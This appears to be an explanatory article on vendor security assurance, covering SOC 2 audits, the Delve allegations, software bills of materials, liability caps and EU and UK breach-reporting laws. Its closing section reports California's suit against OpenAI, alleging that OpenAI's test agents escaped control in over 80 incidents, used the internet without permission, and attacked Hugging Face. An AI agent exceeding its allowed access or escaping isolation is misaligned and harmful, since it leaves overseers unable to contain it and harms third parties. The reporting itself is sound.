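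Many customers accept a SOC 2 report instead of sending vendors their own questions. The report is an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and controls, and the auditor tests the controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

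The company chooses which products the report covers and may leave out the controls of its suppliers. It also writes its own list of controls, within broad criteria. An auditor might therefore confirm that managers review every integration's permissions each quarter, without asking whether a chat tool should be able to export old support cases.

Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of breaches at vendors with and without SOC 2 reports. The nearest figure concerns Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic protections such as patching and secure settings. The UK government says organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Firms that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the difference. The claims also cover every kind of attack, and basic protections on a firm's own machines would do little against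 an intruder who has its backup vendor's credential.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates quickly. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous post from March 2026, accuses the company of faking compliance. It alleges that Delve produced false evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions that audit firms approved without a proper check, and told clients they were fully compliant when it had skipped major requirements. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reports that the author later offered a video and internal chat messages in support.

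Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations and called them "falsified" and "AI-generated". Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but considered them specific enough to take seriously. None of these accounts reports a finding by a court or regulator.

LiteLLM was a Delve client, and attackers altered its package on 24 March, five days after the date of an archived copy of DeepDelver's post. LiteLLM believed the attackers had come in through Trivy, the security scanner in its release process, and no public evidence links that to Delve's work. Even a genuine audit might not have helped, because an auditor could well have counted the use of a security scanner in LiteLLM's favour.

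The allegations against Delve matter more for what they suggest about SOC 2 reports as evidence. A vendor chooses and pays its own auditor, and it often needs the report to close a sale. Its customers want to see that a report exists, and many probably never read it. Oliver complains that the industry has turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise". That weakness would remain even if every allegation proved false.

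### Lists of software components

A software bill of materials lists the packages inside a product, with their versions. It is most useful after a warning about a package. When researchers announced the two altered versions of Axios, a company with complete lists could have checked for them in minutes, while others had to ask each vendor or inspect each program.

A component list doesn't show whether a component is malicious, so it can't prevent the first infections. A list of Orion's components could have been accurate while SolarWinds' build system was adding spying code. Lists also vary in depth. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list at least their top-level dependencies, meaning the packages they chose themselves. In the Axios attack, the malware was one level further down, in a dependency of Axios. A component list also doesn't help against a stolen OAuth token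 or application credential, because the intruder changes no software.

### Contract terms and liability

Customers can write a deadline for breach notices into a contract. EU data-protection law already requires a company that handles personal data for another to report a breach "without undue delay", and many contracts replace this with a fixed number of hours. When the period begins matters as much as its length, because if it begins when the vendor confirms a breach, a vendor that investigates slowly can meet the deadline and still tell customers weeks late. Commvault took more than ten weeks to disclose the possible theft of its customers' credentials.

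A contract can also make the vendor pay for damage, but vendors usually cap the amount, often at about a year's fees. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions. Delta sued, claiming gross negligence among other things. A small firm that subscribes to backup software could recover far less under such a cap, and would rarely find a lawsuit worth the cost.

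Public authorities have had mixed results against vendors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds in October 2023 over its statements to investors about security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. In the EU, a revised product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury and some damage to property and data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not help most customers in the attacks described here.

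### What the rules require

Three EU laws affect vendors. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, and through them their technology suppliers. NIS2, a directive that each member country writes into its own law, covers important organisations in many sectors, including medium and large managed service providers and cloud companies. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software products. It covers an online service only if a product depends on that service, so much SaaS falls under NIS2 instead.

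The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is still before Parliament. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025, and it passed from the Commons to the Lords in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords will return to the Bill on 7 December.

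| Rule | First report to the authorities | Fuller report | Notice to customers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 4 hours after the firm classes an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware | 72 hours after the first report | Without undue delay, if the incident affects clients' financial interests | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | Without undue delay, where appropriate | Countries had to adopt it by 17 October 2024; many were late |
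| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | After becoming aware, with no fixed period | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UK Bill | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | After the full report | Pending |

The UK Bill would close two gaps. The government's *Incident reporting* (2025) explains that a regulated company doesn't currently have to report an intruder who has got in but not yet disrupted the service, and has no duty to tell customers. Under the Bill, it would have to report such an intrusion if the likely impact was significant. A managed service provider would also have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed and tell them why it thought so. These duties will take effect only after further legislation, in which the government also intends to define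 "significant".

The Bill would cover large and medium managed service providers because, a minister told the Lords, they have "deep access into their customers' systems" (Hansard, the official record of debates). A firm of eighty people may well use a smaller provider, which the Bill would normally exclude unless a regulator designated it a critical supplier.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) records a more drastic proposal, an amendment before a Commons committee that would have stopped a managed service provider from serving more customers in a sector than a "critical risk threshold". This is the only one of these measures aimed directly at limiting how many organisations an intruder can reach through one company. But it would have missed much of the problem, because providers share tools. The Kaseya attackers reached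 up to 1,500 businesses through fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers, few of which would have looked dangerously large.

Late government amendments would let ministers restrict technology suppliers they consider risky, according to Townsend (2026) in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*. This power may keep out a supplier with a hostile owner, but it is less suited to a reputable vendor that has been hacked. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes another amendment, tabled on 19 October, which is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

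### Hours of notice and minutes of attack

No notice period in these laws is short enough to protect customers from the first stage of a fast attack. The ConnectWise sign-ins that Huntress confirmed took 141 minutes, about a tenth of the 24 hours that most of them allow for a first report. The Drift intruder copied Cloudflare's support records in three minutes. The first report also goes to the authorities, who then have to decide whom to warn. The period starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, and by then the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations had been inside for 14 days.

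Under the sequence set out in the UK Bill, vendors could warn customers later than they do now. If ConnectWise became aware of the intrusion at 03:44 on 15 October, its first public notice came 38 hours later. Under the Bill, it could have taken 72 hours to file its full report and only then begun identifying the customers to notify. The Bill doesn't stop a vendor from warning customers sooner, but a cautious legal department may do only what the Bill requires.

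Notice is more useful for the search that follows. Microsoft's free plan keeps sign-in records for seven days, so a customer who hears on the third day has about four days to save them. Commvault published its first notice 15 days after Microsoft's warning. By the time it mentioned the application credentials, even the records of paying customers, which are kept for 30 days, would have been deleted. A firm deadline would have helped these customers, as long as the notice mentioned the credentials.

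Customers also have to believe the notice. Business Quarter cites a survey of 1,000 UK adults conducted for Exclaimer, which sells email tools. In it, 46% had questioned whether a message was genuine. A real warning may tell people to change their passwords, just as a criminal's message would. Exclaimer recommends agreeing on a trusted channel in advance, which takes little effort.

### Prevention or paperwork

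The case for regulation is that vendors pay for narrower permissions or separate storage, while most of the benefit goes to customers who can't see whether the vendor has done the work. A vendor that spends more on this than its rivals may lose sales. A legal minimum would apply to all vendors and would protect customers with no bargaining power.

Parts of the EU rules require prevention. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will oblige manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and to provide security updates, which must install automatically by default where suitable. This could reduce the broad default privileges that CISA criticised in 2021. NIS2 requires organisations to take measures that include supply-chain security and stronger logins, and requires their directors to approve those measures. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology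 contracts. For important functions, they must also secure the right to inspect the supplier and have a plan for leaving it. A bank that has practised leaving a vendor should find it easier to switch off a vendor's software.

These duties are so broad, however, that a company can satisfy them with a policy document. None of the three laws names address limits or tokens bound to a key, the measures that would most directly stop someone from using a copied token. A law that prescribed particular techniques would soon be outdated, but omitting them leaves the details to auditors and regulators, who may accept what is easy to document.

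Reporting also takes time during an emergency. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* warns providers that work across the border to expect to report separately to different authorities, each with 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. Flack (2026), in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*, describes many security chiefs as dealing with overlapping regimes. At a small vendor, the people writing the reports may also be the ones who should be revoking credentials. The UK's first report requires only the company's name, the service and brief details, so it should add little work.

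The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) argues that existing frameworks for security and third-party risk remain relevant as attacks get faster. That seems right for rules that make vendors limit access in advance, but it is harder to defend for a yearly questionnaire. The laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether they reduce breaches.

### California's suit against OpenAI

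The rules above mostly apply to companies that intruders have attacked, but California's suit against OpenAI concerns what a company owes when its own agents are the intruders. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares.

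California argues that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored warning signs and misled the public about safety. The state does not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

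In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI company has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. The first argument could work against OpenAI, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. OpenAI's own report also describes agents using the internet without permission in late May, well before the attack. On the other hand, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, and punishing a company that publishes its failures may lead others to publish less.

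California is seeking court orders that would change how OpenAI works, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted only the 53 or so incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not disclose, the penalties would total about $265,000, which is little for OpenAI. A court might instead count each customer who was misled, which would make the total far larger. The court orders probably matter more than the penalties, since they could require OpenAI to have isolation and monitoring in place before a test begins.

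Even a clear win for the state would only partly settle who is responsible for an agent's actions. The state is not seeking damages on Hugging Face's behalf. If a vendor's support agent harmed a customer, the contract between them would probably cap the vendor's liability. In the WorkOS case, the agent belonged to a researcher who might be unable to pay for the harm to WorkOS's customers. A court order is unlikely to reach Storm-0940, so after an attack like the one on ConnectWise, customers can seek compensation only from the vendor or their insurers.
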